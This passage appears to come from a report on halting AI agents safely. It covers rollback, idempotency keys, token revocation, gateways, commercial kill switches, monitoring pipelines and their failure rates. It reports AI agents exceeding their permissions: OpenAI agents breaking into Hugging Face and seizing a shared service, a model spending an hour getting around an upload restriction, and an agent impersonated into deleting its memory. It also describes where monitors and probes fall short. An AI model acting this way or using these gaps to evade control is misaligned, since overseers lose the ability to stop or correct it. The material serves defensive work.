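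The programmer should put the check between batches, because the agent is in a safe state then and in an unsafe one during a batch. A better order of work would make even an abrupt kill fairly harmless. If the program wrote each batch to the new database, confirmed that it had arrived and only then deleted it from the old one, a badly timed kill would leave a hundred addresses in both places, which is a nuisance but loses no data.

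In Yue's case, by contrast, killing the program was the right choice. Her agent was deleting emails it should have kept, so it had no unfinished work worth completing, and it would have deleted more with every second she waited. A person rushing to stop an agent can't work out which of its tasks need time to wind down, but whoever builds the agent can do that in advance.

A halted agent is in a safe state only when its loop, child processes and sub-agents have all ended, nothing is set to start it again, and the organization running it knows whether each action it began took effect. Somebody must also complete or reverse any action left half done.

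### Undoing what the agent did

Cancelling a run does not undo its outside effects, as Agno's documentation warns. When a hosted session goes idle after an interrupt, Anthropic's service saves the state of the agent's working environment, including its files and any half-finished changes. To undo those changes, the shop needs a copy from before the run.

This kind of rollback suits files and databases that the shop controls. When the agent has affected someone else, the shop has to take a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one as far as possible.

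| What the agent did | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote a file | Restore the earlier copy | Other people's changes since then are lost |
| Set a wrong price | Set the old price again | Customers have bought at the wrong price |
| Refunded the wrong customer | Ask for the money back | The customer may refuse |
| Sent a misleading email | Send a correction | The customer may have acted on the first email |
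| Deleted emails | Recover them from the trash or a backup | Some may be gone for good |

Compensating actions should usually run in the reverse order of the original actions, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. If the agent opened an account for a customer and then paid €40 into it, the shop should recover the money before closing the account. Staff should also check each compensating action before running it, because a program that reverses every refund from the past hour would take money from customers whose parcels really were lost.

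In one of the commands in Yue's screenshot, the agent included a note about trashing everything before a certain date. If that command moved messages to a trash folder, as the word suggests, she could have recovered them for as long as her mail service kept them. Designers can deliberately allow for such recovery by giving an agent a tool that moves things to the trash and no tool that erases them.

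### Not doing it twice

A restarted run can also repeat actions that succeeded. If the shop killed the agent program just before the payment company's confirmation arrived, the restarted program will probably make the payment again, and the customer will get €80.

An idempotency key prevents this. The key is a unique label that the program attaches to a request, and it works in four steps:

1. Before asking for the refund, the agent program creates a key, such as "refund-order-1048", and saves it.
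2. It sends the request with the key attached.
3. The payment company carries out the refund and stores the key together with the result.
4. If a second request arrives with the same key, the company returns the stored result and moves no money.

OpenAI uses these keys for messages sent to its hosted agents. It tells programmers to save the key before sending the message, reuse it when retrying after a failed connection, and create a new one for each separate message, even if the text is identical. The same rules suit payments. If the program creates a random key and doesn't save it, a restarted run will create another, and the second request will look like a new refund to the payment company.

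If the key is based on the order number, the program can reconstruct it even after losing its log. But that key would also block a legitimate second refund on the same order, such as one for a broken lid after the shop had already refunded the delivery charge. Adding the reason for the refund to the key solves this. The model shouldn't write the reason, since it might word it differently after a restart.

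The keys work only with services that support them, and a service may discard old ones, so a run that restarts weeks later should look up each order before paying. They also don't help with a mistaken refund that the agent makes only once. Some actions don't need a key if the instruction is worded so that repeating it gives the same result. For example, the program can be told to "set the price to €42" instead of "raise the price by 5%", which would raise the price again each time it was carried out.

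### Keeping the log

This repair work depends on knowing what the agent did. Staff in a hurry may destroy that information by choosing "delete" because it looks like the most thorough way to stop something. In Anthropic's hosted service, deleting a session permanently removes its events and the files it produced, while archiving it blocks further events but keeps the history. The customer has to interrupt a running session before doing either. In OpenAI's service, cancelling the turn keeps the conversation, while deleting the session makes it inaccessible to the customer, though the physical clean-up may continue afterwards.

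Perez found that none of the forty legal instruments in the survey fully specifies what must be preserved after a stop or when operation may resume.

A reader who doesn't know how the service writes its log can also misread it. Anthropic's service records "end of turn" as the reason for stopping whether the agent finished its work or the customer interrupted it, so a reader has to look for the interrupt event. OpenAI distinguishes completed, failed and cancelled turns, but warns that a completed turn doesn't guarantee that every tool succeeded. In Google's toolkit, an aborted run keeps the events the program had already processed and discards any that were still in progress. If a refund went through at that moment, its result could be discarded.

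The agent program can guard against such gaps by logging every action twice, once before it acts and once after. The first entry records the intended action and its idempotency key, and the second records the result. Both should go to a machine that the agent can't alter and that staff won't shut down along with it. After an abrupt kill, any first entry without a second marks an action whose outcome is unknown. Six sub-agents each handling one refund at a time can leave at most six such entries, and the shop can check each refund with the payment company before restarting the agent.

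## Revoking credentials and blocking an agent's traffic

If the agent program ignores its stop flag, or nobody can reach the machine it runs on, the shop can still take away what the agent needs to act. The program keeps running, but the payment company rejects its key, a server between the agent and its tools blocks its requests, or the model's host stops responding. Staff can do any of this from another computer, and none of it depends on the program's code.

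Leaving the process running can save data that a kill would destroy. Suppose the agent that moves customer addresses loses access to the new database just after deleting a batch of a hundred from the old one. The addresses are still in the program's memory, and staff can recover them if they act before the program exits. But if the program keeps retrying, it will resume work once its access is restored, so staff should end the process first.

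### An identity for each agent

Staff can cut off a single agent only if other systems can tell it apart from everything else the organization runs, so each agent needs an account with its own name and credentials. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the documentation for a product that controls agents' traffic, tells customers to register every agent under a unique ID. The customer's identity provider, the system that handles logins, then names both the agent and the person it is acting for in each token it issues. The block is based on the agent's name, and the person's name is recorded only so that staff know whose work the agent was doing.

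The security company CrowdStrike sells an identity service for agents. It told SiliconANGLE in September 2026 that the service grants access only for the length of a task and never gives an agent more privileges than the person who started it. CrowdStrike suggested that separate identifiers could have kept the agents in the Hugging Face incident from working together, though it also said the system isn't foolproof. Identifiers help only where something checks them, and in that incident the shared store would have had to reject the agents' writes.

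Sub-agents complicate blocking. If the refund agent's six sub-agents all use its identity, staff can stop them all with one block, but they can't block only the one that has gone wrong. If each sub-agent has its own identity, staff have to find all seven identities to stop the session. A token that identifies both the sub-agent and the session lets staff block one sub-agent or the whole session.

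### Revoking keys and tokens

A plain key is a random string, so the payment company has to look it up on every request to find out whose it is. Once the shop deletes the key, the next request that uses it fails.

Tokens are less simple to revoke. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs access to accounts, a program typically holds an access token, which it sends with each request, and a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for cancelling a token. The request invalidates that token and, where applicable, others from the same grant of access.

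Many access tokens, however, are self-contained, so the service that receives one verifies it without contacting the issuer. The token states who holds it, what the holder may do and when it expires, and it carries the issuer's digital signature. The service checks the signature and the expiry time, then carries out the request. If the issuer revokes the token before it expires, the service will still accept it until then.

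The login server AuthHero stores refresh tokens and can revoke them, but it doesn't store access tokens and can't revoke them individually. If an administrator asks it to revoke an access token, it returns a success code without looking anything up. Someone in a hurry could easily take that code as proof that the agent has lost its access.

Suppose the refund agent has a self-contained token that lasts 60 minutes, and the shop revokes it after 10. The payment company keeps accepting the token for another 50 minutes. At 2 refunds a second, the agent can issue another 50 × 60 × 2 = 6,000 refunds in that time, or €240,000 at €40 each. In general, if a token lasts L seconds and the shop revokes it after t seconds, an agent that takes r actions a second can still take r(L − t) actions.

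| Arrangement | Longest the agent can act after revocation | Actions at 2 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, revoked after 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 6,000 |
| 5-minute token, revoked just after issue | 5 minutes | 600 |
| Check on every request, with each answer reused for 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 |
| Fresh check on every request | None, apart from actions under way | 0 new actions |

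The 5-minute token allows fewer refunds on average than the table shows. When the shop revokes access at a random moment, the token has on average half its life left, which is enough for 300 refunds. This limit holds only if the shop also blocks renewal. Otherwise the program exchanges its refresh token for a new access token and keeps issuing refunds.

To check every request at 2 requests a second, the payment company would have to query the issuer 7,200 times an hour, whereas a 5-minute token needs 12 renewals. Each check adds a short delay, and if the issuer goes down, the payment company has to decide what to do with requests it can't check. For looking up orders, a short-lived token is probably good enough. For moving money, the extra checks are worth it to avoid 600 wrong refunds.

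Products sold for stopping agents can also leave an agent's existing tokens valid. Okta, whose software manages logins for companies, says that its kill switch for agents requires an administrator to manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. After that, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* has a command it calls a "permanent kill switch", but its table of agent states lists a permanently revoked agent's existing tokens as valid until they expire.

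### Refusing requests at a gateway

The shop may not control how the payment company checks tokens, but it can make all of the agent's traffic pass through a gateway, a server that can refuse a request before it reaches the payment company. The gateway can check each request against an up-to-date list of blocked agents, so it can stop a blocked agent even when its token is still valid.

MintMCP, which sells a gateway for agents' tools, describes a switch that makes the gateway reject every tool call across an organisation. Sessions already in progress fail on their next request. The switch cuts off people as well as agents, so it is suited to emergencies. The administrators' pages keep working so that someone can turn the gateway back on.

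The effect of a block depends on where the gateway sits. If it is between the agent program and the model, a block prevents new replies, but the program can still carry out tool calls it has already received. If it is between the program and the payment company, a block stops payments at once, but the model keeps producing text, which may include messages telling customers that their refunds are on the way. If an agent is paying out money, operators should block its access to the payment company before its access to the model.

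### Isolating the machine and suspending the account

Cutting the agent's machine off from the network blocks every outside service, including ones nobody knew the agent was using. Other software on the machine loses its connection too, though administrators usually keep one open for themselves. Isolation doesn't stop work on the machine itself, so an agent that is deleting local files will continue until it has carried out the instructions it already has. If the model runs on the same machine, it can keep producing new ones. When the agent program runs on a developer's servers, isolating the shop's computers may not affect it.

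The party that hosts the model can suspend the shop's account and refuse all its requests. This is useful when nobody at the shop is awake to act, or when the shop itself is the problem. Every agent on the account loses its model, but this is still far narrower than withdrawing the model from all users. The shop's payment key keeps working, and the host can't tell whether the program has switched to another supplier's model.

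### Two commercial kill switches

MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch. According to MuleSoft, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a tenant (a customer organisation's entire account). A soft stop lets work in progress finish, while a hard stop cuts traffic immediately. The company says that killing an agent instantly revokes its tokens and blocks the credentials it relies on, and that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it." At the product's release, MuleSoft also said that a block takes effect at every model proxy (a gateway in front of a model) at once and that neighbouring agents will refuse the blocked agent's requests. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* repeats the evasion claim and attributes it to MuleSoft.

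These are the maker's claims, and its customer documentation describes a narrower control. According to that documentation, the control blocks an agent only at model proxies where the customer has applied the policy, and only on gateways the customer runs itself. A person has to review a flagged agent before anything happens to it. The policy also compares IDs character for character, so an agent whose ID is misspelt in the list of blocked agents is not blocked.

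The company also says that one "Restore" command returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the freeze, with no manual data repair. This can be true only of the agent, because a customer who received a mistaken refund still has the money, and other systems may have changed during the freeze. The documentation gives the button the narrower label "Restore Model Access".

CrowdStrike told SiliconANGLE in September 2026 that it had no kill switch for rogue agents, at least in the form customers might expect, but it launched one on 3 November. CrowdStrike (2026) says the AI Kill Switch "terminates malicious agents in real time" and keeps them from running again anywhere in the organisation. According to the press release, as quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), the switch also cuts off the agent's access to the company network,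 an authorised administrator has to trigger it, and an audit trail records every use.

EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the control available on launch day did less. It blocked an agent's access to models through a connected gateway, either CrowdStrike's own or another company's. CrowdStrike still planned to add a way to end the agent on the machine where it runs, but gave no date. A separate CrowdStrike announcement is consistent with this report, describing control over model access and a foundation for coordinated containment. The page with the stronger claim also warns customers to base purchases on currently available features. At launch, then, a customer could count on a block at the model gateway, but as described above, tool calls that the program has already received can still go through.

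Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, calls such a switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button", in a CSO Online quote carried by Slashdot. In her view, its usefulness will depend on how quickly someone detects the trouble, which environments the switch covers, and whether the attacker has also got into the security system. MuleSoft advises customers to test the switch by killing and restoring an agent that isn't doing real work, so that they don't have to try it for the first time in an emergency.

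### Shared keys and second routes

If the shop's website uses the same payment key as the refund agent, revoking the key stops the refunds but also stops the shop from taking orders, so a manager on a busy Saturday will hesitate. By the delay formula, each minute of hesitation allows another 120 refunds. To avoid this, the shop has to give each program its own key in advance.

Replacing a shared key can also fail to stop an agent. MuleSoft's gateway can fetch keys from a central vault, so when an administrator changes a key there, every proxy uses the new one on its next call. This helps after a theft because the thief has only the old key, although that key still works until the company that issued it cancels it. It doesn't stop a misbehaving agent that goes through one of those proxies, because the proxy uses the new key for the agent's calls too.

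An agent may have a second route to the same service. The gateway might block the refund tool while the agent can still log in to the payment company's website through a browser, or use an old key it finds in a file to connect to the company's service directly. This can happen without any plan to escape, because a model that receives an error often tries another way to finish its task, and it may not be able to tell a deliberate block from any other error.

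MuleSoft says that alternate paths through its proxies don't help a blocked agent, but that doesn't cover connections that bypass the proxies. The shop can close such routes by allowing the agent's machine to connect only to the gateway, and by keeping the payment key in the gateway, where the agent can't get it. It should then switch the gateway to "refuse" and ask a test agent for a refund. If the refund goes through, a route around the gateway is still open.

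A gateway can't block an agent that was never connected to it, and some agents aren't on any list a company keeps. Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security* reports that CrowdStrike's software detects more than 1,800 different AI applications on companies' devices. Probably few security departments have approved all the ones on their own machines.

### An agent under a person's own login

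The agents that people install for themselves are often the hardest to cut off. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenClaw, when set up on a personal machine, has access by default to all the files, credentials and services on it. If an employee runs it that way, a payment company sees only her account. According to CrowdStrike, as reported by Techzine, such agents' behaviour is virtually indistinguishable from a legitimate user's.

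The shop can lock her account, but then she can't work either, and she may be the person who knows how to stop the agent. Changing her password may not be enough, because a browser that is already logged in can stay logged in after the change. Isolating her laptop works better if the agent runs on it. In their experiment, Shapira and colleagues put each agent on a separate virtual machine, where its owner could grant access service by service, such as permission to read a calendar but not to change it. An owner can withdraw one of these permissions without locking anyone out.

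### When the gateway itself fails

Like a stop flag, a gateway can fail closed when it can't reach its list of blocked agents, which halts every agent until the list is available again. It can instead fail open and let requests through. This keeps the shop's business running during the outage, but it may let a blocked agent back in, possibly during the same incident that led the shop to block it.

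Failing closed is the better choice for refunds, because customers can wait an hour, but it could be dangerous for an agent that controls a water supply. As a compromise, the gateway can keep its last copy of the list and refuse everything once that copy is more than, say, 60 seconds old. A newly blocked agent can then issue at most 120 more refunds during an outage, and agents already on the list can issue none.

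Wrong settings can have the same effect as failing open, but without an outage to draw attention to them. MuleSoft's product uses one policy to flag suspicious agents and another to block them, and the customer must set, for each one, which part of the token contains the agent's name. If the two settings differ, the second policy checks for a different name from the one the first policy flagged, so the agent isn't blocked. If the customer adds no detection rules, the first policy detects nothing and forwards every request.

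### Stop commands from the wrong person

If anyone can trigger a stop control, an attacker can use it against the shop. A competitor who could forge a stop order could halt the shop's refunds during the Christmas rush. An agent that takes stop orders in conversation is especially vulnerable, and Shapira and colleagues showed that an attacker needs little to exploit it.

In a two-week test, twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, who had no authority over Ash, repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred him to Chris. The second researcher then changed his own Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash checked his user ID, which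 doesn't change with the display name, and refused again.

He then opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation or its earlier suspicions from this channel, and it accepted him as the owner because of his name and tone. This led to the shutdown and handover of privileges that Perez recounts. The files Ash deleted held its memory, tool settings and records of dealings with people. Ash also let him change its name.

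Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, so that the check would also apply in new channels. They call this a partial remedy that works only on Discord. It also relies on the model to compare the IDs. Ordinary code in the agent program could compare them before the message reaches the model, so the wording of the message couldn't affect the result.

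Stop orders can also come from other agents. In another of the team's tests, a researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" with him and keep a link to it in its memory. He could still edit the document online, and he later added a holiday, "Agents' Security Test Day", on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. When he reminded Ash to check the date, it tried to get them to shut down. Ash also shared the link with other agents without being told to.

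In a third test, Ash apologized to a researcher for naming her in a public post without her consent. She used the apology to demand one concession after another, until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but each time it answered the next person who spoke to it, because it had no way to halt its own processing. One message from its real owner reversed the decision to leave.

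These were single cases that the team set out to provoke, with agents running on the model Kimi K2.5, so they show that the attack is possible and say little about how often it would succeed. That is enough reason to follow Perez's advice and have a separate system check stop orders. The procedure might run as follows:

1. An administrator logs in to a separate control system with a password and a second proof, such as a code from a physical device. The system identifies the administrator by permanent account ID, whatever the display name.
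2. The system checks whether that account may stop this particular agent, and how widely.
3. It writes an order containing the agent's ID, the action, the time and a number it never uses twice, and adds a digital signature.
4. The gateway checks the signature, rejects any order that is more than 30 seconds old or repeats a number, carries out the rest and logs them.

The time and the number keep an attacker from resending a genuine order recorded earlier. A "restore" order would be the most useful to steal, because it could bring back an agent that staff had blocked for good reason.

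Strict checks take time, so how strict they are should depend on how much damage a false order could do. The shop might let any employee pause the refund agent, but require two administrators to halt the whole tenant or restore a blocked agent. MuleSoft advertises that staff can trigger its switch from Slack or Microsoft Teams. This saves minutes, but an attacker who steals a chat account may be able to stop the business. Permanent IDs don't protect against an attacker who is logged in as the real administrator.

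Administrators also need a way to get access when the login system is down or an attacker controls it. Companies often keep an emergency account for this, with its credentials locked away and an alert whenever anyone uses it.

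## Monitoring sessions to decide when to stop

A person or program has to activate each of the controls described so far. In the refund example, the shop's staff took 30 seconds to notice the problem, which is optimistic for an agent that runs all night. A monitor can shorten that time. Monitors are software, often models themselves, that examine sessions and flag or block what looks harmful. The company that hosts a model is well placed to run a monitor because every request passes through its servers, but it can't monitor a model that someone runs on a private machine.

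A host can monitor at four points, and the faster methods generally have less to go on. The delays in the table are rough.

| Method | What it examines | Delay | What it can set off | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier during output | The text so far, or the model's internal activity | Under a second | Cutting off the reply, or passing the session to a slower monitor | Harm spread over many ordinary steps |
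| Check on a tool call | One proposed action | Up to a few seconds | Blocking the call, or pausing it for a person | Harmless-looking calls that do damage together |
| Review of a whole session | Instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results, in order | Minutes to hours | An alert, a pause, or suspension of the account | Work split between sessions |
| Search across accounts | Patterns that many sessions share | Hours to days | Suspension of linked accounts, or new rules for the faster monitors | A single rare act |

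### While the model is writing

A model produces text in tokens, each about the size of a short word. For each token, it computes many numbers, called activations, that carry information about the text so far and what may come next. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The developer builds one by recording the activations for many harmful and harmless exchanges and finding weights that separate the two groups. The probe then multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the host can cut off the reply or send it to a slower monitor.

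A probe takes almost no extra compute to run because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. In 2025 Anthropic found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, and that they worked well as a first stage, with a more compute-intensive classifier checking whatever they flagged.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares two systems of this kind, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's examines the user's input and the model's output together, while Google DeepMind's examines only the input. The output matters a great deal for agents, since a harmless request can lead to a harmful tool call. Known jailbreaks still worked more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried. Both systems are meant to detect people misusing a model, not a model that goes wrong by itself.

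Probes may help with the second problem too. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model games a task, earning a good score without doing the work as intended. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes for deception can miss a model trained to treat harmful behaviour as right. These probes detect a conflict between a model's actual goal and the one it presents, and such a model may have no such conflict. Haralambiev also proves that if the conditions that trigger the harmful behaviour are complex enough to look random, no probe that runs in a practical amount of time can do much better than guessing. The proof doesn't show how often real models meet this condition.

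### Before a tool runs

A check on a tool call pauses the call while ordinary code or a second model examines it. Code is enough for a rule such as "never refund more than the customer paid". A model can handle vaguer questions, such as whether an email reveals private information. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks a risky one or asks the user.

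A host that runs only the model can withhold a reply that contains a harmful tool call, but it can't block the call once it has sent the reply.

Checking calls one at a time doesn't work well for agents that run for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused limited internal use of a long-running model because it failed in ways earlier tests hadn't covered. In one case the model spent an hour finding a way around a restriction to upload its work to the code-sharing site GitHub, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI concluded that monitoring individual actions no longer shows where a long run is heading, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

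### Reading whole sessions

A monitor that has the whole session can connect a customer file the agent opened at step 3 with an email it sent at step 9. It may also have the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. This reasoning can show why the agent took an action that looks innocent in the log.

The chain of thought may become less useful for deciding when to stop a session. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Stronger base models and some design changes improve the first ability. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can improve the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect,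 but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor this way.

Reading sessions afterwards can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to write a rule for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to look for mistakes in real conversations, with users' reactions as a clue. If several of the shop's customers reply "I never asked for a refund", something has probably gone wrong, even if every tool call looked normal. By then the money has gone, but the shop can stop the agent before the next night's run.

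### Searching across accounts

Some patterns show up only when a host compares many sessions. Suppose one in every 1,000 ordinary sessions triggers a weak warning. An account with 200 sessions would have 0.2 warnings on average. If 10,000 accounts each have 200 sessions, and the sessions are independent, about 11 accounts will reach three warnings by chance, but almost certainly none will reach six. An account with twelve warnings is worth investigating, even if no single session would justify a stop.

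The same approach can link accounts that target the same company or send the same unusual text. A person who splits a harmful job among twenty accounts may get past every monitor that looks at one session at a time. But a shared pattern doesn't prove bad intent, because a popular template or a bug in a widely used agent program could also produce it.

### From an alert to a stop at OpenAI

OpenAI has described in some detail how it combines these methods for its own research and internal use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), explains how a case moves through such a system:

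1. Probes run on every token and pass possible problems to slower, more expensive monitors.
2. Those monitors examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces the activity.
4. If an important security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

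The pause goes through a central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, explains the delay. The monitor sends the job's ID to Control Room, and the servers that run the model refuse the job's next request. But the servers temporarily store recent permissions, so a cancelled job can continue until its stored permission expires. Depending on the risk, the monitor can raise an alert or pause the job directly. Control Room fails closed, which means that it blocks requests by default if it fails.

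These times would be too long for some agents. If the shop's agent made 2 wrong refunds a second and the alert, the decision and the stop each took as long as OpenAI allows, the agent would make 2 × (1,800 + 1,800 + 35) = 7,270 wrong refunds, or €290,800 at €40 each. Making Control Room instant would prevent only 70 of those refunds, so such an agent still needs an automatic limit on what it pays out.

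OpenAI said in August that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. The company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Monitoring can only catch problems in the activity it covers, and Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a test for the evaluation organisation METR, found gaps in OpenAI's coverage as it stood in July.

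### When almost every alarm is false

Even a monitor that covers every session and is rarely wrong can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose a host has a million sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would flag 9 harmful sessions and about 5,000 harmless ones each day.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
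|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 994,990 |

If a person spends five minutes on each false alarm, reviewing them all takes about 417 hours a day, which is full-time work for 52 people on eight-hour shifts. Only about one alarm in 557 is real, so a single reviewer would see a harmful session roughly once every 46 hours of work. These figures don't measure how well people judge cases under those conditions.

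The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

share = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the proportion of sessions that are harmful, c is the proportion of those that the monitor catches, and f is the proportion of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. Catching all 10 harmful sessions instead of 9 would barely change the share. Reducing f would help far more, but for half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 9 harmless sessions in a million.

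This is why hosts use several stages. Suppose a slower monitor checks the 5,009 flagged sessions, keeps 90% of the harmful ones and clears 98% of the others. About 8 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, which take 9 hours to review instead of 417. However, the two stages together catch 81% of harmful sessions rather than 90%. The calculation assumes that the second monitor can distinguish the first one's false alarms from real cases. If both flag sessions for the same alarming words, the second may clear far fewer than 98%.

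The host could skip the review and stop every flagged session automatically, but this makes sense only if the harm it prevents outweighs the trouble it causes. With 5,000 needless stops for every 9 useful ones, a stop that costs a customer €2 in delay is worthwhile only if each harmful session would otherwise do more than about €1,100 of damage. Stopping is much easier to justify for a session that may be breaking into a hospital's computers than for a single €40 refund. A weak signal can instead trigger a less disruptive response, such as holding the next tool call for two seconds while a better monitor checks it. Suspending a whole account needs stronger evidence.

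### Predicting trouble a few steps ahead

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to predict harm before it happens, whereas most monitors look for harm that is happening or has already happened. They start from the observation that an agent can leak data through steps that each look safe, such as reading a confidential file, writing a summary and emailing the summary outside the company.

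After each step, the monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be reversed. Twelve rules turn this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The "violated" level is permanent because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

The researchers then counted how often agents moved from each level to each of the others, and treated these frequencies as probabilities. This is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. Across all their tasks, an agent at the mild level had a 13% chance of going straight to a violation at the next step. It had a 74% chance of staying at mild and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, from which the chance of a violation was 7%. The probability of a violation within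 two steps is therefore

0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

The monitor does the same calculation over a longer stretch, using separate probabilities for each type of task. When the result passes a threshold, the monitor can block the action, warn the model or pause for human review. Each check usually takes less than a microsecond because the probabilities are calculated in advance.

To test it, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and computing tasks, which gave 357 recorded runs. They used 285 to estimate the probabilities and 72 to test the monitor. The monitor detected 36 of the 38 violations in the test set (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before they occurred, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A small language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Showing that model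 the three most recent actions raised its detection rate to 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%.

The type of task may explain most of SafetyDrift's good results. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, but only 6 of the 157 system administration and debugging runs did. A monitor that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every communication and data-handling task would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). SafetyDrift's results were almost exactly the same, so the experiment doesn't show that following the agent's steps adds much to knowing the type of task.

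The definition of a violation is also crude. The monitor can detect that an agent sent an email after opening sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed the sensitive parts first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some of their "violations" may therefore have been harmless, and that simulated tasks may not represent real use. In their model, every agent would eventually commit a violation if it ran forever, because risk can accumulate but never goes away. They point out that real agents finish their tasks and stop.

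More than half the test runs contained a violation, far more than in a host's ordinary traffic. At a million sessions a day, an 11.8% false alarm rate would produce 118,000 false alarms and require more than 9,800 hours of review. If the refund agent takes 8 seconds a step, a warning 3.7 steps ahead leaves about 30 seconds, which is enough time for software to pause the run but not for a person to read it.

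### The Hugging Face incident

In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, monitoring tools raised alarms weeks before anyone understood what was happening. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

It isn't clear how many agents took part in the break-in. Goodfire describes a group of hundreds. Perez's figure of about 1,200 is for agents that exchanged messages inside OpenAI, some of which may never have touched Hugging Face. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says the recovered record contains about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, or nearly three a minute.

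OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence of events:

- On 26 May or thereabouts, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message channel and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop it.
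- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. Security tests resumed two days later.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents to the break-in.

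Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It contained the intrusion on its side, but that didn't stop the agents, and on 19 July agents were still gaining wider access inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reports that it had shut down all work using that family of research models. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

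Tracing the source took days because each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face's disclosure, quoted by Cyber Daily, described many thousands of actions from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", directed through public services. Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An OpenAI alert two days later showed unusual activity inside the company but gave no sign of a connection to the activity at Hugging Face. The link emerged when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had also found one of OpenAI's server names.

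Monitoring the agents' sessions could have revealed the connection much sooner, since the agents were openly looking for material on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning had focused on staff using coding agents, not on research runs like these. The company says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but building a monitor to catch a known incident is easier than building one to catch future incidents.

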